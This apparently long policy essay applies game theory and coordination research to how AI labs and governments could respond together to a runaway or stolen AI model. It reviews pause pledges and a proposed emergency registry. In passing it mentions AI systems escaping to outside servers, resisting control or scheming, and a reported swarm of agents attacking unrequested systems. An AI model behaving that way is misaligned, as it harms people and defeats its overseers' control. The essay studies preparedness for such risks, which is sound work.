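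Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use a well-known puzzle to show that a public statement can be useful even when everyone already knows it is true. Two children, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. At first neither can. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. Since he did not, she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. If the father had told each of them in private, Alice could not have drawn this conclusion, because she would not have known that Bob knew.

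Unreliable messages make it hard to create common knowledge at a distance. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy in the valley only if they attack together, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. General A sends a messenger, who might be captured, to propose an attack at dawn. A will not attack unless A knows the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B now needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

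No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. If some plan could guarantee it, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages with which the plan works. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message does not arrive. The plan would therefore work with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

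Real organisations seldom insist on certainty as the generals do, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players who accept some risk can also fail to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version about two people meeting for dinner, and the same payoffs can apply to two labs deciding whether to pause. There is a 49 per cent chance of an emergency, which only the first lab can detect. Each lab gets 2 if both pause in an emergency, or if both carry on in normal times. A lab that pauses alone loses 4. All other payoffs are zero. When the first lab detects an emergency, its computer emails the second lab's computer, which automatically confirms. The computers go on confirming each other's confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost.

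If the second lab hears nothing, it carries on, because there is probably no emergency. Suppose the first lab sends its warning and receives no confirmation. Either the warning or the confirmation got lost, and the warning is slightly more likely, because the second lab sends a confirmation only if the warning arrives. The chance that the second lab heard nothing and will carry on is therefore more than half. Pausing is worth less than ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 on average, while carrying on is worth at least 0, so the first lab carries on. The same argument applies to the second lab if its first confirmation goes unanswered, and to every later step. Both labs therefore carry on even after seventeen confirmations, although both know there is an emergency.

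Rubinstein thought that real people would not behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the paradox depends on an unrealistic assumption that everyone's perfect rationality is common knowledge. Both are probably right about people, but the game is still a useful warning against plans in which each side waits for one more confirmation. If the two labs agree to act on a single warning, with no replies, the first can pause after sending it and the second after receiving it. With these payoffs, the plan makes sense for the first lab if the warning has at least a two-thirds chance of arriving. The labs also do not usually have to pause at the same second. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many practical systems can attain, and these are enough for actions that only have to happen within a set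 time of each other.

Whether people act together can also depend on who talks to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people will join a revolt only if enough others do, and each knows only how willing their own contacts are. Suppose four labs would each pause if at least three of the four did. If each talks to two neighbours in a ring, every lab knows that three labs, including itself, are willing. But it does not know whether its neighbours also know of enough willing labs, so nobody pauses. Now suppose three of the labs all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them. There are still four links, but the three labs know that they are all willing and that they all know it, so they pause. Private calls between pairs of labs may therefore achieve less than one call that includes everyone who has to act. *Faulty Communication*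 likewise found that Rubinstein's problem can persist among players who meet publicly in groups but never all together.

In experiments, people are also more willing to risk coordinating when information is common knowledge than when it is private. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a game in which participants could gain by coordinating with a butcher, but only if he too knew that day's price for hot dogs. About 10 per cent took the risk when they learned the price privately, just under half when they also knew something about what the butcher had heard, and about 90 per cent when the price was common knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), more people took such a risk after a loudspeaker announcement than after a messenger told both partners.

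### Signals that guide without commanding

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will think of it too. Such a place is called a focal point. A shared intent can supply focal points for a crisis, and simple ones probably work best. Five labs are more likely to converge on "stop the model" than on "reduce its use by 35 per cent", unless they agreed on that figure beforehand.

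A trusted signal can make it rational to follow a shared plan that nobody enforces. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator or device recommends an action to each player, and each does best by following the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* uses a traffic light as an example. Even with no police nearby, a driver generally does well to go on green and stop on red.

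*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews an example of Aumann's that a simplified AI story can illustrate. After a cyberattack, two labs want to restart their services, but the damaged power supply cannot support two full restarts.

| | Restart slowly | Restart fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Restart slowly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Restart fully** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

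If each lab chooses at random, their best equilibrium is for each to restart slowly two-thirds of the time, which gives each an average of about 4.67. Now suppose a mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both labs restart slowly, only the first restarts fully while the second goes slowly, or the reverse. Each lab hears only its own instruction. A lab told to restart fully knows that the other will go slowly, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A lab told to go slowly thinks the other is equally likely to do either, so it expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey and average 5 each, even though the mediator has no power over them.

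Such a mediator resembles the convener of a crisis response, but its advice has limits. In a single prisoner's dilemma, no advice would lead a lab to pause, because the lab does better by carrying on whatever it learns about the other lab. Forges and Ray also describe a game in which two players would average 4 if they committed in advance to a mediator's choice, but would ignore the mediator's advice and get 3 if they were free to. Most participants in laboratory experiments do follow a mediator's recommendations, though Forges and Ray find it hard to establish why. Labs might be less likely to follow a mediator that, unlike the New York Fed in 1998, had money at stake.

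In a 1972 book on the theory of teams, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied an easier problem, in which the members of a team know different things and act separately but all want the same result. Because communication takes time and effort, the team has to decide who should learn what, and what each member should do with the information. This describes an army under mission command reasonably well, at least in principle, and perhaps the engineers who tracked the Conficker worm. But team theory leaves out the conflict of interest between rival labs. A plan that would be ideal if everyone wanted the same thing may fail as soon as one lab sees a chance to win customers.

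### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate better when they know exactly how much is needed to avoid a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten and did not mention the climate. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

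In ten of the groups, the students knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Ten other groups knew this too, but their loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For the remaining twenty groups, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. In half of these groups, the size of the loss was also uncertain.

| What was uncertain | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
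|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions. When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and one student caused each of the two failures by buying far fewer. Students pledged slightly more when they did not know the threshold, but at least three-quarters broke their pledges.

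A known threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt because it changes what one more chip is worth to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents to each of the ten students, including the buyer. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range also lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. The group gains €2 from the chip, but the buyer loses 80 cents. When the threshold is certain and everyone else has contributed a fair share, the last chip needed saves its buyer €15.

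Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how precise knowledge of the threshold has to be. The extra chip is worth buying if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least 95 cents, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. They then tested ranges narrower and wider than that, with ten groups for each. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four groups avoided the loss for certain, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss, and the proportion of students who kept their pledges fell from 80 per cent to 55 per cent.

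These students played only once for real, so they could not watch one another and adjust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game in which groups of six had to reach a contribution threshold to avoid losing 90 per cent of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 contributed $101, so cooperation weakened but did not collapse.

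Some groups got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. At a threshold of $120, three of the ten groups without a warning would have escaped disaster, compared with four of the ten told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and seven of the ten told that it lay between $108 and $132. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance.

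Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these findings to AI companies, which disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and cannot see how their rivals plan to respond. The comparison is useful, but Mengesha attributes the collapse both to doubt about what others will do and to uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold, and the latter had no such effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Publishing planned responses would reduce doubt about what others will do, and so help in a stag hunt. It would help less when the threshold itself is very uncertain, because a lab that knew exactly what its rivals intended could still lose more than it gained by holding back.

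Nobody can predict to within 10 per cent how capable a model must be before it could escape its developers, so labs attempting long-term restraint probably resemble the groups with the widest range of possible thresholds. Cooperation may be easier in an emergency that has already begun. If investigators know which servers a stolen model is running on, the threshold is certain, because every owner of those servers has to shut the model down. If nobody knows how many other copies exist, the threshold is uncertain again.

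### How well do the models fit companies and states?

The payoffs are the least realistic part. No lab could say whether a joint pause is worth five times as much as carrying on, and it would know even less about a rival's payoffs. Two labs might disagree about which game they are playing. One that fears a catastrophe may see a stag hunt, while another that doubts the danger sees a chance to gain customers. The first would then be wrong to trust the second, even if both had signed the same statement.

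The models also treat each lab or government as if it had a single set of aims. The caveats in Afghanistan often came from bargains between political parties at home, and a lab's safety staff, chief executive and investors may want different things too. A chief executive who needs to raise money next month might give much less weight to the future (a lower δ) than the engineers who would have to deal with the consequences in five years.

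Real players are also unequal. A lab that is far ahead may be able to withstand a pause that would ruin a smaller one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which three rich and three poor players had to reach a known threshold together. Non-binding pledges greatly improved their chances, because the rich could signal that they would contribute more and the poor were willing to believe them. This suggests that unequal labs could benefit from a plan in which those with the most to spare contribute more, provided everyone can tell how much would be enough.

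Simple models can also underestimate how much people will cooperate. They predicted that students facing the widest range would buy no chips, yet those groups bought about 77. Some of the bankers in 1998 may likewise have paid partly out of public spirit. But company directors answer to shareholders, so they may find it harder to be generous than students with €11 each.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should change the incentives instead of relying on fear of a threshold. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If enough others join, and a country would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by staying out, it will want to join too. The members can impose this penalty without a common superior. Cloud providers or governments could similarly withhold computing capacity from a lab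 that ignored an agreed trigger, but only if they controlled most of what the lab could use and were willing to lose its business.

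## What could AI companies and governments agree on before a crisis?

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, so AI companies and governments may not need to settle how dangerous a runaway model would be before agreeing on a shared intent. If they had to, they would probably never agree on one. The people who run AI companies disagree about whether such a model could kill millions of people or would mainly be expensive and embarrassing. Governments disagree too, and some worry more about a rival's use of AI than about losing control of their own.

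### Agreeing on acts without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same law for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some supporters think people have duties to nature, some value stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

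His other main example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small differences in sentences affected crime. The members gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

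People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) notes that almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Other people then have to decide what the principle requires, often "at the point of application". Sunstein also observed that when people in legal disputes disagree about an abstraction, they tend to move to something more particular.

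AI companies and governments could agree on specific actions before a crisis, even if they have different reasons for taking them. For example, a lab that fears human extinction, a cloud provider that fears lawsuits and a government that fears espionage could all promise to keep a rented machine's logs for thirty days after a warning. A vaguer promise to "act responsibly in an AI emergency" would leave the engineer on duty to work out what it meant.

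They could also agree on some steps to take before they know who caused an emergency. In 2025, the research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which officials and analysts played the American president's security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could not easily do both. Some steps seemed sensible in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. However, all the players represented the United States, so the exercises did not test whether China would agree to these steps.

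Disagreements about why to take an action matter more when the action costs more. A company that thinks the danger is small may still keep logs, because storage is cheap, but it has little reason to suspend its best product.

### Five things to agree on, from easiest to hardest

A common vocabulary and severity scale would probably be the easiest thing to agree on. Nuclear regulators already have an international scale for accidents, so an official who receives a warning knows what the sender means by "serious". AI has no equivalent. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the term "loss of control" appears in a Californian law, a European code of practice and some companies' own policies. Experts still define it differently. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses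 the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a capable model escaped to ten servers and engineers could remove it in an afternoon, that might count as loss of control under the first definition but would not under the second.

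A shared scale requires its users to hold some meetings and give up some freedom to call their own accidents minor. They could check whether they interpret the scale the same way by rating the same past incidents separately and comparing the results.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows where such a scale might fail. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, a lesser alert or neither, and applied them to ten incidents. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour, each only moderately serious by itself. The researchers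 escalated the case by treating the images as one incident, although it did not reach the required level in any category of harm on their numerical scale. That decision must have involved some judgement, so two companies using the same scale might decide differently.

Notification carries more risk for a company, because reporting an accident may lose it customers or lead to lawsuits. The recipient can check when a message arrived, but not what the sender left out or failed to notice. Gomez and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed. Under the Californian law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may discover a theft quickly but have no way of seeing what the thief does next. Gomez and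 colleagues would therefore escalate any theft of weights at once, much as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

The planned American-Chinese channel is an attempt to let the two governments notify each other. Chinese officials would at least have a category for a warning, because China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

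Deconfliction requires participants to reveal some of what they are doing during the emergency. If two labs' security teams are both probing an attacker's servers, each may mistake the other for the attacker unless they share their IP addresses. An intelligence agency that asks a company to leave a server alone reveals its interest in that server. Participants can usually tell afterwards whether someone interfered with their work, but they may never learn about an undisclosed operation.

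Mutual aid means lending engineers, computing capacity or expert analysis. The lender gives up people it may need itself, and those people may see a competitor's secrets or reveal their own employer's. Checking that the promised number of engineers arrived is easier than checking that they were the right ones. Governments would probably need this help more than labs would because, as players in the RAND exercises pointed out, most AI talent works for private companies.

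Simultaneous restraint, in which everyone stops doing something at once, is the hardest thing to agree on. A company can lose revenue and its lead over competitors, and a government may fear losing a military advantage. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a lab has stopped training a model in its own data centre, although anyone can check that a public chatbot has gone offline.

Gruetzemacher suggests making some of this restraint automatic. He distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which work like the automatic halts on a stock exchange and allow a quick restart. For a hostile AI he recommends increasingly severe measures, from isolating a system to shutting down networks and eventually power stations, kept in place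 until the authorities confirm that the threat is gone. Applying either approach globally would require arrangements between countries.

An automatic trigger could appeal to rivals because none of them would have to stop first. But a false alarm would affect every participant, and somebody must still decide whether an incident is an accident or a deliberate escape. Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, the issues rival governments would probably argue about most.

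The order of the five is approximate. A lab might find it easier to lend a competitor two engineers than to admit that it has lost its weights.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies leave a "coordination gap". Each policy lists what would make that company tighten its precautions, but companies do not know what the others would do if prevention failed, so they would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. He attributes the gap partly to incentives, because a company that prepares uses its own resources while everyone benefits.

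He proposes a Scenario Response Registry to close the gap. An independent technical panel with rotating members would first choose a set of scenarios, which might include a model that copies itself to outside servers without becoming more capable. Labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan for the scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so that other participants could compare them and nobody could later claim to have promised something else.

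A public authority would maintain the registry and look for gaps and conflicts between plans, such as four labs all expecting to rent emergency capacity from the same provider. Many people could see the scenarios, but only the authority and the participants concerned would see the plans. The panel would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Participants who filed good plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing or the right to bid for government contracts. They might also post a bond or take out insurance, and forfeit the money if their declared trigger occurred and they did not act. Regulators could audit participants with weak plans more often and require them to hold more capital.

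Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist. Strategic ambiguity gives managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and a written trigger takes some of that room away. The rewards and forfeits are supposed to outweigh this loss, but they would have to be large. If a lab promised to suspend a model that earns $20 million a day, and expected the suspension to last ten days, keeping the promise would cost $200 million. A $50 million bond would cover only the first two and a half days, so the lab would need another reason to comply, such as its reputation or fear of the danger itself.

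Another objection is that the plans could be empty promises. A dated plan backed by money is more credible than a press release, but the threat of losing that money also encourages companies to promise little and define their triggers narrowly. Mengesha also worries that some participants will file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Drills could expose a lack of capacity, for example if nobody at a cloud provider answers the emergency number, but they would reveal much less about whether a company would give up $200 million.

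The plans might also expose secrets to rivals. A lab's trigger could reveal how it detects theft, and a government's plan could reveal which services it would protect last. Mengesha would limit access and delay the release of some information, but a registry full of emergency plans would still attract spies. Participants could reveal less by filing what they would do but not how they would know when to act. The others would then have to rely on a trigger whose reliability they could not judge.

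Mengesha considers a single global registry unrealistic and suggests starting within one country, between two friendly governments or among a few labs, using formats that others could adopt later. He answers the objection that nobody could enforce the plans by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. This is convincing for emergency contacts and rules on keeping logs, which are useful even if only half the relevant companies take part, but less convincing for agreements to hold back at the same time, which may fail if even one company carries on.

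### What governments would need to prepare

A registry also depends on clear triggers and on governments that can respond to them. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. The available warnings came mainly from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommended a shared definition, regular exercises and protected ways for employees to report problems, and suggested that governments consider making companies report incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven possible warning signs, including scheming, deception and manipulation. Such a list would help people notice problems, but companies and governments would still have to agree on how much deception justifies shutting down a system.

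In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises, rather than trying to predict which would come first. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biology and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, so that the scenarios would not all resemble one another. An earlier American list of what the country needed for national emergencies was skewed because twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind it involved terrorism.

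The researchers then considered capabilities such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list.

They judged that all but one of the thirteen capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need twelve of them at once and might fail if it lacked any one of those. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every way of setting priorities except one, which counted only capabilities likely to decide the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with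 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

Mengesha and colleagues concluded that governments should choose a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, and check which working relationships with labs, suppliers and foreign regulators they could rely on. The ratings support this only weakly, because the team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and a capability as broad as mobilising institutions is bound to look useful in most scenarios. But the recommendation would take little effort to follow, and the wrong contact details in the Conficker response show why it could help. Foreign governments and companies would at least know whom to call, even though a lead institution could not give orders abroad.

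### A hypothetical theft

Suppose a lab called Alder discovers at six in the morning that someone has stolen the weights of its best model. The thief is already running copies on machines rented from two of Alder's rivals, Birch and Cedar. Birch, which is from Alder's own country, is unknowingly hosting copies there and in an allied country. Cedar is hosting others in a rival state, where it is based. The companies and everything that follows are hypothetical.

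Without an agreement, Alder spends the morning trying to find out what happened. Its lawyers advise against telling competitors, and no law clearly requires a report because nobody has confirmed any harm. In the afternoon an Alder engineer calls a friend at Birch, who believes the story but cannot search customers' machines based only on a phone call. Birch's managers ask for evidence, and Alder hesitates to describe how its model behaves. Late that evening Birch identifies a suspicious account in its home country, closes it and wipes the machines. The thief notices and moves the work abroad. Alder's government learns of the theft at about the same time, the allied government has heard only rumours, and nobody has contacted Cedar.

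Now suppose the companies and governments have agreed only to notify one another. By eight o'clock both cloud companies and all three governments know about the theft. This is a large improvement, but each still has to decide what to do. Birch closes the account at home by ten, while its office in the allied country waits for a court order. Alder's government would have preferred Birch to leave the machines running so investigators could trace the thief. Cedar acknowledges the warning and asks for proof, and officials in the rival state wonder whether Alder is trying to shut down a legitimate competitor. By evening the thief knows somebody has discovered the theft, and copies are still running in two countries.

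In the last version, everyone has also declared a response to this kind of theft, and the caveats that limit it.

| Participant | Declared response | Declared caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Describe the model's typical activity within an hour and lend engineers to help with the search | Will not share the weights or details of its safeguards |
| Birch | Search for matching activity, save the logs and cut off all copies at an agreed time | Needs a court order to act in the allied country |
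| Alder's government | Alert the other governments and name one agency to coordinate | Will not disclose intelligence sources |
| Allied government | Have a judge available to consider an order within six hours | Covers only machines on its territory |
| Cedar and the rival state | Acknowledge the warning, search with Cedar's own staff and save the logs | Make no promise to shut anything down |

Alder sends its description by seven. Birch finds both groups of copies that morning but leaves them running, because shutting down one group would warn the thief. The judge in the allied country issues an order by one o'clock. At three, Cedar reports some matching activity and confirms that it is saving the logs. At four, Birch cuts off its copies in both countries at the same time. Cedar does not cut off its own, but nobody had counted on it to do so. Alder's government has spent the day preparing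 to block traffic from Cedar's machines and trying to persuade the rival state to do more.

This outcome is much better, although copies are still running in one country and the thief still has the weights. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it, and Birch has only contained this one. Waiting until four also gave the model several more hours to do harm. If it had been attacking a power grid, Birch might have been right to cut off the first copies immediately, even though this would have warned the thief.

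The caveats helped because the others could plan around them, whereas allies in Afghanistan sometimes discovered one another's limits during an attack. Declaring a caveat also has risks. A thief who knew that Birch needed a court order in the allied country would probably rent machines there first. A company might also declare a caveat just to avoid an expensive duty, but the others would learn of the caveat before the crisis and could look for someone else to do the job.

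### Who decides what the agreement means?

Suppose Birch also finds a third group of machines, whose activity only partly matches Alder's description. The thief may have retrained the stolen model, or an innocent customer may be running something similar. A hospital is using the service. Birch promised to cut off copies of the stolen model, but nobody discussed a case like this.

If each participant interprets the agreement for itself, Birch can decide within minutes, because it knows its customer and doesn't need anyone's permission. But it earns money from that customer, and the hospital might sue if Birch is wrong. Alder has the opposite bias, because it wants the copies gone and would lose nothing if a competitor's customer went offline. Self-interpretation would also make the registry's bonds nearly worthless, since a company could avoid forfeiting its bond by deciding that the trigger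 had not occurred.

A technical panel could judge more impartially whether the model was Alder's. In Mengesha's proposal, the panel chooses scenarios and sets the standards for auditing plans, so ruling on live cases would be a new job. Its members would have to be on call at night and have quick access to both companies' data. They would still have no special expertise in how much risk to the hospital's patients is acceptable. The rival state would also be unlikely to accept rulings from a panel another government had set up.

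A convener could suggest a step that Birch and Alder might both accept, such as disconnecting the machines from the wider internet while the hospital finds a replacement. It could do this without settling whose model it was. But Birch or Alder could refuse, and Cedar might distrust a convener from Alder's government.

The participants could use all three, with the panel advising on the facts and the convener proposing what to do. But Birch would still control its own machines, so in practice it would make the final decision unless its government intervened. The others could mainly make a self-serving interpretation harder to defend.

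They could also prepare for such disputes by arguing about similar cases in drills. Sunstein describes how judges who disagree about theory reason by analogy from cases they agree on. If everyone had accepted in a drill that a provider should isolate a doubtful machine but not wipe it, Birch's night staff could reason from that case. The analogy might still be a bad one. Influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

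## What have AI companies promised to do if their rivals do the same?

The public promises of real AI companies are much vaguer than Birch's promise to cut off stolen copies at an agreed time. Most concern how fast companies should develop new models and have little to do with the first night of an emergency. A few come close to conditional pledges, which are promises to act if named others do the same. A company that keeps a conditional pledge doesn't have to fall behind alone, but the pledge works only if everyone can tell when the others have acted.

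### From OpenAI's charter to the pacing letter

OpenAI made an early and unusually generous promise in its 2018 charter, when it was still a small non-profit. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details of the promise to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

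OpenAI said it would give way to a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, but it would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. The rival did not have to promise anything in return, so this was more an offer than a conditional pledge. OpenAI does not appear to have acted on it. Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), yet OpenAI kept competing. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or not careful enough, and nobody else has standing to dispute that judgment.

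At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. But each company set its own thresholds and assessed its own models, so all sixteen could keep the promise and each stop at a different point.

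Anthropic came closer to a conditional pledge on 4 June 2026, in a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune (2026) reported that this would require several well-resourced leading labs, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms. Anthropic expected to slow or pause too if the others verifiably did.

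That condition is demanding and may never be met, because it probably requires Chinese labs to stop. Anthropic also did not settle which labs or countries had to take part, or who would verify that they had stopped. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a writer for the Council on Foreign Relations called the idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race could not slow down.

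OpenAI wanted governments to decide the pace of innovation. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June 2026, says the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". This position commits OpenAI to very little until a government acts. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had "shared safety bars", but he did not say when OpenAI would slow down.

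On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories and listed Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

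*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. They did not promise to slow down themselves, and they acknowledged that no lab was in a position to do so alone. Axios made the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the signatories would prefer a joint slowdown to winning, though, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, and better ways of checking on one another could help them a good deal.

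| Promise | Trigger | Act | Who judges | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | OpenAI | Apparently never invoked |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company cannot keep a model's risks below its own threshold | Do not develop or deploy the model | Each company | Voluntary, with no penalty |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Leading labs in several countries verifiably stop | Slow or pause | Unspecified | Condition unmet |
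| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Governments decide on a pace | Unspecified | Governments | A policy position |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | None | None by the signatories | Nobody | A request to Washington |

### What binds Anthropic, and what it asks of others

On 12 September, Amodei tried to turn these sentiments into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

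His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. The third was for democratic governments to seek whatever agreement was possible with authoritarian ones.

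On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation and described some steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Measure | What Anthropic does itself | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them employee-like access | Governments should require this of every frontier company |
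| A wait before a new model helps build its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, by law |
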